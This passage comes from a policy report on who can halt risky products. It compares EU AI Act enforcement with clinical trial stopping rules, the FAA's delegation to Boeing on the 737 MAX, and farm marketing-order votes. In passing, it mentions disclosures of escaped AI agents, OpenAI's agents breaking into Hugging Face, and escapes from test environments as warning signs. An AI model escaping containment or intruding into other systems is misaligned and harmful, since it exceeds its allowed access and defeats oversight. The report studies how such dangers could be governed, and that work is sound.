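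The case for the workshops is that the companies had knowledge the chairs needed. Most of the people who have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities work at a developer or under contract to one, and rules written by people who had never seen such tests might have required useless ones. The workshops let companies share that knowledge without deciding the text. The companies also couldn't block the rules by holding out, because the Commission could have written binding common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

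Developers had some leverage, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been an embarrassment. They may have used it on the most important point, which is who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under the Code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, explains them to the AI Office and makes the first judgment about whether its models meet them, though the AI Office can disagree.

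### Signing and refusing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused in July 2025, as PPC Land reported at the time, and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI without penalty and keep selling its models in Europe. The Act still binds it, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies, and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. xAI has to do this for copyright and transparency, and Meta for everything the code covers.

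Signatories of the Code got two advantages. The AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Neither protects a signatory from a restriction, and Meta, which refused to sign, can also face one.

### The first months of enforcement

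The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, and *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though they reportedly include Chinese companies and some of the most advanced developers.

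Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models for failing to answer.

The Commission's language became harsher in September, after the disclosures about escaped agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it.

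The Commission had apparently not restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the companies had already paused some of the riskiest work themselves. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Officials have not yet shown how long they would keep talking to a developer that refused to fix a dangerous model.

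## Who can stop a clinical trial

Drug regulators have stopped risky trials for decades, while the European Commission has had the power to recall an AI model for only a few months. Regulators share the job with several other bodies. In a typical late-stage trial, doctors randomly assign patients to receive either a new drug or a comparison treatment, such as a placebo. The trial is usually *blinded*, so neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which. Someone still has to check the unblinded results during the trial in case the drug is killing people, and that task mostly goes to outsiders.

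### Who sees the results and who decides

The *sponsor*, often a drug company, pays for the trial and runs it, so it is the party a halt would restrict. When patients risk death or serious harm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly recommends that the sponsor set up a *data monitoring committee* of outside doctors and statisticians. US rules require one only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed such committees in 1967 because they doubted that people close to a trial could judge its results objectively.

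| Body | What it sees during the trial | What it can stop | Does the sponsor have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Usually only blinded data | Its own trial, at any time | – |
| Monitoring committee | Results for each treatment group | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations | Yes |
| Ethics board | Usually only blinded data | The trial at the institutions it oversees | No |
| FDA | Safety reports and whatever else it obtains from the sponsor | Any trial that needs its permission | No |

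An ethics board approves a trial before it starts and can suspend that approval, for example after unexpected serious harm to patients. The monitoring committee knows more than the board but has less power. It advises the sponsor, sometimes through a steering committee of researchers, and the sponsor formally decides whether to accept the advice.

The sponsor can therefore veto a halt that the committee recommends, but not one that the FDA orders. The FDA's power protects patients only if the agency finds out about the danger. The FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation a committee makes, but its rules on urgent reports of serious, unexpected harm apply only if the sponsor concludes that the drug may well be the cause. A sponsor that disagreed with its committee could also reject that conclusion, and the FDA might hear of the problem late.

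The sponsor or the steering committee appoints the monitoring committee, whose members are paid. The FDA says members should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also advises against choosing people with strong views on the treatment. But it warns that too strict a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, many of whom have worked with sponsors before.

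### Clinical holds

The FDA stops a trial by issuing a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends an ongoing one. Anything less than a hold is "solely advisory", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). While an ongoing trial is on hold, the sponsor can't recruit new patients, and those already taking the drug normally have to stop unless the FDA decides continuing is safer for them.

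The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a clinical hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk to patients, unqualified investigators and, in later-stage trials, a design that clearly can't answer the trial's question. The FDA can also order a hold if the sponsor has supplied too little information to assess the risks. Like a licence requirement, this gives the sponsor a reason to supply evidence.

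Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, the head of the relevant review division usually decides whether to halt the trial and can give the order by telephone. The FDA must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The sponsor then has to answer every deficiency, and the FDA has 30 days to respond to a complete answer. Congress wrote the second deadline into law, as the FDA noted when it amended its rules.

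Suppose the FDA imposed a hold on 1 March. It would have to give its reasons in writing by 31 March. If the sponsor sent a complete answer on 15 April, the FDA would have to reply by 15 May, but it could keep the hold in place. Only the FDA can lift the hold. A sponsor that disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider, and the trial remains stopped in the meantime. After a year on hold, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

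These rules are clearer than the ones the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, because the grounds are public and the sponsor knows what it has to answer. But they are not especially fast. Anthropic's eighteen-day suspension would have ended before the FDA's deadline for explaining a hold. The FDA also imposes the hold, judges the sponsor's answer and hears the first complaint, so a mistaken hold can last a long time.

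### A stopping rule fixed in advance

A monitoring committee that reviews a trial's results repeatedly will sometimes see an apparent harm or benefit that is only luck. To judge whether luck could explain a difference, statisticians calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two treatments were equally good. By convention, researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. But if a committee applies that threshold at four evenly spaced reviews, a drug with no effect will cross it at least once about 13 per cent of the time.

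The usual solution is to agree on a *stopping boundary* before anyone sees results. The cardiologist Nissen (2006) writes in *ADAPT* that the most common kind is one that the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979. It requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early on, and less as data accumulate. The table applies it to an invented trial with two equal groups, in which the committee looks at the results after every 50 deaths. The boundary keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5 per cent.

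| Total deaths | p-value needed | Smallest difference that counts | Apparent reduction in deaths if the drug is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00005 | 40 against 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 65 against 35 | 46% |
| 150 | 0.019 | 90 against 60 | 33% |
| 200 (end of trial) | 0.043 | 115 against 85 | 26% |

In this example, the boundary is a gap of 30 deaths at every review. A gap that large is extraordinary among 50 deaths but much less so among 200. If the count after 100 deaths is 62 against 38, the committee continues the trial because the gap is only 24, even though a single test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

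The rule limits everybody's discretion. Because the sponsor accepted the line in advance, it can't easily call the evidence too weak once the line is crossed. The rule also makes it harder for a nervous committee member to stop the trial over a gap of 24. Committees still use some judgment because they also weigh side effects against benefits. They usually require less proof to stop for harm than for benefit, since they don't need to be nearly certain that a drug is killing people before taking patients off it. But the FDA says a committee may want firmer proof of a side effect if the drug also seems to be working.

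### The end of torcetrapib

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and hoped it would prevent heart attacks. Its ILLUMINATE trial had 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. About half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, and the rest took atorvastatin alone. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that Pfizer had invested nearly $1bn in torcetrapib and expected the trial to run until 2009.

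The monitoring committee reviewed deaths every month and a wider set of outcomes every quarter. After its quarterly review in late October 2006, it told Pfizer that the trial could continue. On 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important new heart drugs in decades. The next day the committee counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it.

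Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports that the committee had set its boundary for deaths in advance, at a p-value of 0.01. A simple calculation that treats the groups as equal in size gives a p-value of about 0.007 for 82 deaths in one group and 51 in the other. If one of those 82 deaths had occurred in the other group, the p-value would have been about 0.012 and the results would not have crossed the boundary.

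Berenson writes that the committee called Pfizer on Friday evening, while DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006), relaying the FDA's account, puts the notification early on Saturday. Pfizer's chief scientist heard at 7 a.m. on Saturday. By 8 a.m. senior executives were on a conference call, and less than three hours later they decided to stop the trial. They told the trial's doctors to take patients off the drug, informed the FDA at 4 p.m. and announced that night that they were abandoning torcetrapib altogether, which went further than the committee had recommended.

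The figures of 82 and 51 deaths date from that review. The causes of death listed in the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) add up to 89 and 55. The final analysis, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007), put the risk of death 58 per cent higher with torcetrapib, with a plausible range from 14 to 119 per cent. The researchers could not establish why the drug was harmful, but the halt was clearly right.

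It probably helped that the people who saw the data were not the people who wanted the drug to succeed. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the results before 2 December, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Executives who had watched the gap widen for months could have prepared reasons to dismiss it. AI developers' own staff, by contrast, see test results first.

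But ILLUMINATE was an easy test of Pfizer's willingness to stop. In the formal model, a developer refuses to halt when it would profit from continuing, and by that Saturday Pfizer no longer would. A heart drug that increased deaths had little chance of approval, and Berenson notes that stopping before the drug went on sale spared Pfizer the kind of lawsuits Merck faced over its painkiller Vioxx. The case doesn't show what a sponsor would do if its committee found a smaller danger in a drug that could still earn billions.

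### The Vioxx trial and its monitoring committee

Merck's VIGOR trial came closer to that situation. It compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems. But 0.5 per cent of them had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent on naproxen, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports.

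The committee monitoring Merck's Vioxx trial noticed heart problems while the trial was running. At its last meeting, in December 1999, it decided that they weren't serious enough to stop the trial but asked Merck to analyse them. The analysis counted heart problems only up to a date about a month before the cut-off for stomach problems. Three heart attacks in the Vioxx group happened after the earlier date, so the article Merck submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* included only 17 of the group's 20 heart attacks.

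Accounts differ on who chose the date. In one, Merck proposed it and the committee's chair agreed. The researcher Thomas Schnitzer told Pharm Exec that the committee set the date itself, though he was then working with a company that had a deal with Merck. If Schnitzer is right, the committee was responsible for a rule that made the drug look safer than it was.

Critics also objected to the chair's finances. According to NPR's chronology of the affair, *Timeline* (2007), he disclosed on 7 February 2000 that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock, and on 6 March he signed a contract to advise Merck on Vioxx for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in all. Nobody has shown that the money affected his decisions, and he had joined in asking for the heart analysis. But he had a financial stake in the company he was judging, and the public didn't know. The FDA's current draft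 advises against both ties.

The committee's decision to continue the trial is easier to defend than the chair's finances. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the excess of heart attacks could have meant that Vioxx was dangerous or that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that the trial's researchers favoured the second explanation. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* includes a defence of Merck that cites about 60 earlier trials, with some 10,000 patients, which had found no statistically significant excess of such problems.

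A later trial settled the question by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Its monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after five years on sale. If the VIGOR committee had recommended a halt in December 1999, only the trial would have ended, and patients could have kept buying the drug until Merck or the FDA acted.

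### Trials stopped too early

Committees also stop trials because a drug seems to work so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients the comparison treatment. This can be a false halt. In the invented trial above, the committee can stop for success at the first review only if the drug appears to cut deaths by at least 75 per cent. Few drugs are that good, so if a trial stops there, chance has probably made the drug look better than it is.

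If the drug really cuts deaths by 20 per cent, roughly 4 per cent of such trials would stop for benefit by the second review. Each of those trials would show a reduction of at least 46 per cent, more than twice the true figure. Doctors who relied on that estimate might accept side effects that the real benefit didn't justify. Stopping early also leaves less evidence on how long the benefit lasts and which patients get it. For these reasons the FDA wants committees to recommend stopping for benefit only when the data are compelling.

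Early results can exaggerate harm in the same way. In December 2004, soon after Merck withdrew Vioxx, NIH officials halted ADAPT, a trial of naproxen and another painkiller for preventing Alzheimer's disease, and warned that naproxen might cause heart attacks and strokes. Patients called their doctors in alarm. Data published two years later showed a 57 per cent higher rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease with naproxen than with placebo, but the plausible range ran from 13 per cent lower to 181 per cent higher (p = 0.13).

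Nissen notes that the monitoring committee hadn't recommended the halt. NIH officials, who had access to the unblinded data, looked at it after the alarm over similar drugs and stopped the trial. Under an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, they could not have stopped it. A later analysis that combined earlier studies estimated the risk with naproxen at 0.97 times the normal risk, which suggests that the drug did not harm the heart.

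The NIH's director called the halt a precaution, and committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. But the evidence here was very weak, and the halt made the trial's results hard to interpret, which wasted much of what the participants had contributed. Nissen argues that the steering committee should have refused to let officials see the data early, and that the monitoring committee should have resisted the interruption. This would have protected the trial from a government agency's worries, much as blinding protects patients from a company's bias in favor of its product.

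### Without an agreed endpoint or comparison group

A numerical stopping rule requires agreeing in advance on what to count (the *endpoint*) and what to compare it with. VIGOR counted heart attacks but lacked a comparison that could explain them. Some trials have no control group, so researchers have to compare their patients with similar people treated in the past. RAPS reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for medical device makers, complained that the FDA's draft guidance doesn't seem to account for such trials. The draft does mention them, but only briefly.

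The lack of a control group matters more for some harms than for others. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is so rare that a single case may be enough to implicate a drug. A heart attack in an elderly patient is weak evidence against a drug unless researchers know how many heart attacks to expect without it.

AI produces both kinds of harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was clear without a control group that something had gone wrong. But if cyberattacks became more common after a developer released a model, it would be hard to tell how many would have happened anyway. A developer can compare a new model with an older one on the same test, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but this measures behaviour in a test, not harm in the world.

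Stopping boundaries also rely on repeated events. ILLUMINATE's committee acted after 133 deaths, but nobody would want to wait for a series of AI catastrophes. A rule for AI would have to count warning signs instead, such as escapes from test environments or success at dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about how well these predict a disaster. A developer could therefore accept every number in a report and still deny that the danger justified a halt. Pfizer had much less room to argue because it had agreed to count deaths. The right to reject the committee's advice did no harm in ILLUMINATE, but it would be more dangerous if an AI developer held it.

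## Safety findings delegated to Boeing and the 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer sees its own test results before the regulator does, and in the United States its employees also make many of the official findings that an aircraft meets the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify a Boeing aircraft, or ground one, without Boeing's consent. But it relied on Boeing for most of what it knew about the 737 MAX, which it certified in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

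### Employees who act for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate to qualified private people the examinations, tests and inspections that a certificate requires. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme the FAA introduced in 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays the people in its unit, and their finding that a part of an aircraft complies with a rule has the same effect as an FAA engineer's. Under Anthropic's draft bill, AI developers would also pay their evaluators, but the evaluators would work for another organisation.

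The FAA writes the safety standards, chooses which findings to delegate, makes the rest itself and audits the manufacturer's unit. It also issues the *type certificate*, which approves a design. Each finished plane then needs an *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA can let the manufacturer's unit issue airworthiness certificates.

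### The case for relying on Boeing's engineers

The FAA delegates mainly because manufacturers have the engineers and the data. After the crashes, it asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's ODA unit and 45, including 24 engineers, in the FAA office that oversaw it. To do the unit's work itself, the office would have had to grow more than thirtyfold, and it would probably have had to hire many of the new staff from Boeing. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), on the aviation blog View from the Wing, the whole FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers.

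Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work, and the panel concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. In the years before the crashes, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and accidents on US airlines had killed one passenger in more than a decade. Good pilots and maintenance contributed to that record, but a certification system that regularly approved dangerous designs could not have produced it.

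Delegation works well for ordinary findings. Most parts of a new aircraft resemble parts that engineers have tested many times under clear rules, and the manufacturer has little to gain from a wrong finding. The panel examined two such areas of the MAX, its electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wings) and its ability to fly in icy conditions, and found no serious problem with either.

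### How MCAS changed

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and gave it larger engines that changed how the plane handled. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which can push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the system to low speeds, where the plane had handled poorly in tests near a stall, and let it move the stabiliser further.

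MCAS took its readings from only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. If a pilot took ten seconds to respond, the stabiliser would move more than twice as far.

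The panel found no studies that supported the four-second figure, so the FAA was partly responsible for the mistake. But Boeing had evidence against the figure that the FAA lacked. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces what happened to that evidence and to other warnings:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
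|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic | Nothing that the committee could find, although at least four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan told the FAA |
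| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger, low-speed version | Hours later the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings | The representative didn't pass the concerns on |

Boeing had a lot of money at stake in how the FAA judged MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m on every MAX if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400m.

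The House report, written by Democratic staff, accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment", but ordinary confusion could also explain some of the evidence. The report acknowledges that not every omission broke a rule, and that nobody has established whether Boeing coordinated the redesign with its request to change the manual.

### A power the FAA had no reason to use

The FAA initially delegated to Boeing the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will demonstrate compliance, and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated that review too. Boeing didn't update some of its submitted documents to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's analysis of what could go wrong, too late to influence the design, and the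 important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the FAA knew MCAS existed. But Boeing had spread the details across several documents and briefed separate groups of officials, so it was difficult for anyone at the agency to see how much the system mattered. The panel thinks FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA could have withheld the certificate until Boeing changed MCAS, even if Boeing objected, but the officials with that power didn't know enough about the system to see a reason to use it.

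The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA still badly misunderstood MCAS and didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. A company can therefore follow every disclosure rule and still leave a regulator ignorant if the rules don't require the right information.

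In at least two cases, FAA specialists recognised a possible danger and their own managers overruled them in Boeing's favour, so control of information doesn't explain everything. One case concerned the MAX's rudder cables and the other concerned lightning protection on the 787, a larger Boeing aircraft.

The expertise argument was right that Boeing's representatives would notice the problem with MCAS. In 2015 one of them asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger the system, and the June 2016 concerns were about much the same weakness. But the representatives lacked the independence to act on what they knew. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

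Boeing's procedures also told representatives to try to resolve problems within the unit before involving FAA experts. Representatives who spoke to the FAA directly had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. These rules probably spared the agency many trivial questions, but they also let colleagues with a schedule to meet decide which questions were trivial. When another Boeing engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation, which occurred in both crashes, was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he didn't think so.

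Expertise is therefore a reason to let a manufacturer run tests and make routine findings, but a poor one for letting it decide what the regulator needs to look at. The panel noted that other authorities publish criteria for which items must come to them, usually based on how critical or novel an item is and whether similar ones have caused trouble. MCAS should have qualified as novel. But such criteria also depend on honest descriptions, and Boeing's staff had agreed in 2013 not to emphasise that MCAS was new.

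Heavy delegation can also weaken the regulator's expertise, making it harder for the regulator to tell which work it should take back. The FAA office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some new to the work, and the panel suspected that the FAA's engineers lacked the insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved.

### Three days in March 2019

A new design can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it. After that, the planes keep flying unless a regulator intervenes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor set off MCAS. On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it didn't ground the MAX.

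Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators then acted on different evidence:

| Date | Regulator | Grounds for stopping flights |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Both planes were nearly new and crashed soon after take-off |
| 12 March | European Union | It couldn't rule out that the crashes had similar causes |
| 13 March | United States | Satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the flights |

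On 12 March the FAA said it still saw no basis for a grounding. By the time it changed its mind, Canada had acted too. The FAA knew more about the design than the Chinese and European regulators did, yet it acted last because it wanted positive evidence that the two crashes were linked, while they were satisfied with a serious possibility. After two similar crashes in five months, their standard was better, because a few days of unnecessary cancellations would have done far less harm than a third crash. China may have had mixed motives, since it was developing a competing airliner, but it made the right decision.

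Boeing could not block any of these orders. Each regulator could stop flights in its own airspace without waiting for the others, so the FAA's hesitation didn't keep the MAX flying over China or Europe. A company can prevent a halt by controlling information only until a disaster or a determined investigator reveals the facts, and by then it may already have done the harm.

The more serious missed chance to stop flights came in the months between the crashes. By December 2018 Boeing had given the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS, so Boeing's earlier silence does less to explain why the agency let the plane keep flying. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX and understood the danger much better than before, but it relied on pilots to follow the new instructions while Boeing worked on a repair.

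### Who let the MAX fly again

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. Boeing redesigned MCAS, but the FAA decided when the plane could return to service in the United States, and foreign regulators made their own decisions. The FAA (2021) reviewed safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent team of specialists in aircraft safety and flight testing that the agency set up to evaluate the redesign.

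Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced even the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was checking an assumption about reaction time that had failed before the crashes, and it was doing so under intense public scrutiny. An agency that tests a company's product can still lose some independence if the company helps run the test.

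The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to stop manufacturers from controlling what the FAA knows:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command works and how it can fail.
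- The FAA must approve the employees a manufacturer chooses to act for it.
- A manager who interferes with those employees' work for the FAA can face a civil penalty.
- The FAA can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

A disclosure rule of this kind would have covered MCAS whatever Boeing called it. Such a rule helps less when a regulator has the information and doesn't act. In February 2021, before the FAA had implemented most of the reforms, the DOT Office of Inspector General wrote that it wasn't clear the agency could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

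### Taking back the final signature

The FAA withdrew only part of Boeing's delegated authority. In November 2019 it took back the right to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787, after finding production defects. Boeing could keep building both models, but FAA inspectors had to approve each plane before delivery. The agency could therefore restrict Boeing's authority without halting production, though the extra inspections took its own staff's time.

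Officials first tried to restore the authority to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA kept the authority.

The second attempt was more careful. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, so the agency could compare their findings. The FAA (2026) reported that the findings on production quality were comparable over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft again. The agency continues to inspect and audit production.

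Alternating weeks with Boeing gave the FAA better evidence than Boeing's assurances could, because both groups inspected the same models from the same factories. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them with its own, and they may be less strict once the comparison ends. Eight months is also too short to show how they would handle a rare defect that was expensive to fix.

The FAA also learned little from the test about the kind of finding that went wrong with MCAS. Inspectors at the end of a production line check whether a plane matches its approved design, and a MAX with the original MCAS could have passed because the dangerous software was part of that design. Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates doesn't let it approve the designs of the newer MAX 7 and MAX 10.

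## US farm rules that need a vote of those affected

American farmers can vote to block some of the federal rules for their markets, whereas Boeing had no vote on whether its aircraft could fly. Under the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937, the Secretary of Agriculture can issue a *marketing order* for a crop or for milk, usually in one region. An order for fruit, nuts or vegetables can limit how much of the crop goes on sale, keep small or low-grade produce off the market, or hold back part of a large harvest. A milk order sets minimum prices for farmers. The Secretary normally can't start an order unless two-thirds of the farmers who vote approve it.

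The orders bind *handlers*, the firms that pack, process or ship farm products. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture § 608c*, no order applies to a farmer acting as a farmer, though a limit on what handlers may sell also limits what farmers can sell to them. A court can fine a handler up to $5,000 for each day it breaks an order. Handlers are the restricted parties, but the law gives their consent much less weight than farmers'.

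### What each group can block

Farmers can approve an order by two-thirds of those voting, or by voters who produced two-thirds of the volume represented in the vote. To block it, opponents need more than a third of both the votes and the volume. If 100 raisin growers vote and ten of them grow 70 per cent of the raisins, those ten can approve an order that the other 90 oppose. But no small grower can block an order alone to demand a payment, so the rule avoids the bargaining problem that Buchanan and Tullock saw in unanimity.

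The two counts can differ a good deal. In January 2026 California's raisin growers voted on four changes to their order, and all four passed. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported that one change won 67.5 per cent of the growers who voted, barely enough, but those growers produced 81.65 per cent of the volume. It would still have passed on volume if a few small growers had switched sides.

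The Secretary also seeks handlers' consent by offering them a voluntary agreement with the same terms as the order. If handlers of at least half the volume sign and farmers approve, the order takes effect. If the handlers refuse, the Secretary can still issue the order after finding that their refusal tends to obstruct the purposes of the Act and that the order is "the only practical means of advancing the interests of the producers". The Secretary has no such power to override a refusal by farmers.

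The law makes an exception for some canned and frozen fruit by giving processors a veto over orders that restrict them. An order on cherries, apples, cranberries or grapefruit for canning or freezing needs the approval of processors who handle more than half the volume, and the Secretary can't overrule them.

### The New York milk vote of 1938

In 1938 the Secretary proposed an order setting minimum prices for milk sold in and around New York City. The dealers wouldn't sign an agreement, so the Secretary put the order to a vote of farmers. *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939), the Supreme Court case that followed, reports that 33,663 of 38,627 valid votes were in favour. One cooperative, the Dairymen's League, cast 22,287 of those favourable votes. The table compares the actual result with what would have happened if the League had abstained or voted no.

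| The League's choice | Votes in favour | Votes cast | Share in favour | Two-thirds by number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes yes (actual result) | 33,663 | 38,627 | 87.1% | Yes |
| Abstains | 11,376 | 16,340 | 69.6% | Yes |
| Votes no | 11,376 | 38,627 | 29.5% | No |

The League could have defeated the order by itself, unless the remaining supporters had produced two-thirds of the milk. It had this power because the Act lets a cooperative vote on behalf of all its members. The League's decision supplied 58 per cent of the votes, and members who disagreed could not vote separately. The vote therefore reflected far fewer independent judgments than the total suggests.

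Outsiders now find it hard to tell when a cooperative's vote has decided a referendum. University of Wisconsin Extension's *The Referendum Process for Federal Milk Marketing Orders (FMMOs)* explains that the US Department of Agriculture keeps each farmer's and cooperative's vote secret.

### Ending an order

An order continues until the Secretary ends it. The Secretary must end or suspend an order that no longer serves the purposes of the Act. For some crops, the Secretary must first give two committees of Congress 60 days' notice and reasons. Farmers can also force the Secretary to end an order if a majority of them favor ending it and that majority produced more than half the volume. The order then stops at the end of the marketing period.

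Farmers may find it harder to end an order than to start one. Approval depends only on the votes cast, but the clause on ending an order refers to a majority of all the farmers who produced the crop. Suppose a region has 1,000 growers of equal size and 300 of them vote on a new order. Two hundred votes in favor are enough to start it. On the law's wording, 501 growers would have to favor ending it to force the Secretary to do so.

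Handlers can't end an order by voting. A handler can petition the Secretary to change the order or grant an exemption on the grounds that the order is unlawful, and can then go to court. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the government can still ask a court to enforce it, but a handler who petitions in good faith can't be fined for violations committed while the Secretary considers the petition. This is a sensible way to protect honest appeals when a violation costs farmers some income. It would be a poor rule for an AI halt, because a developer who petitioned in good faith could keep running a dangerous model without being fined until the government ruled.

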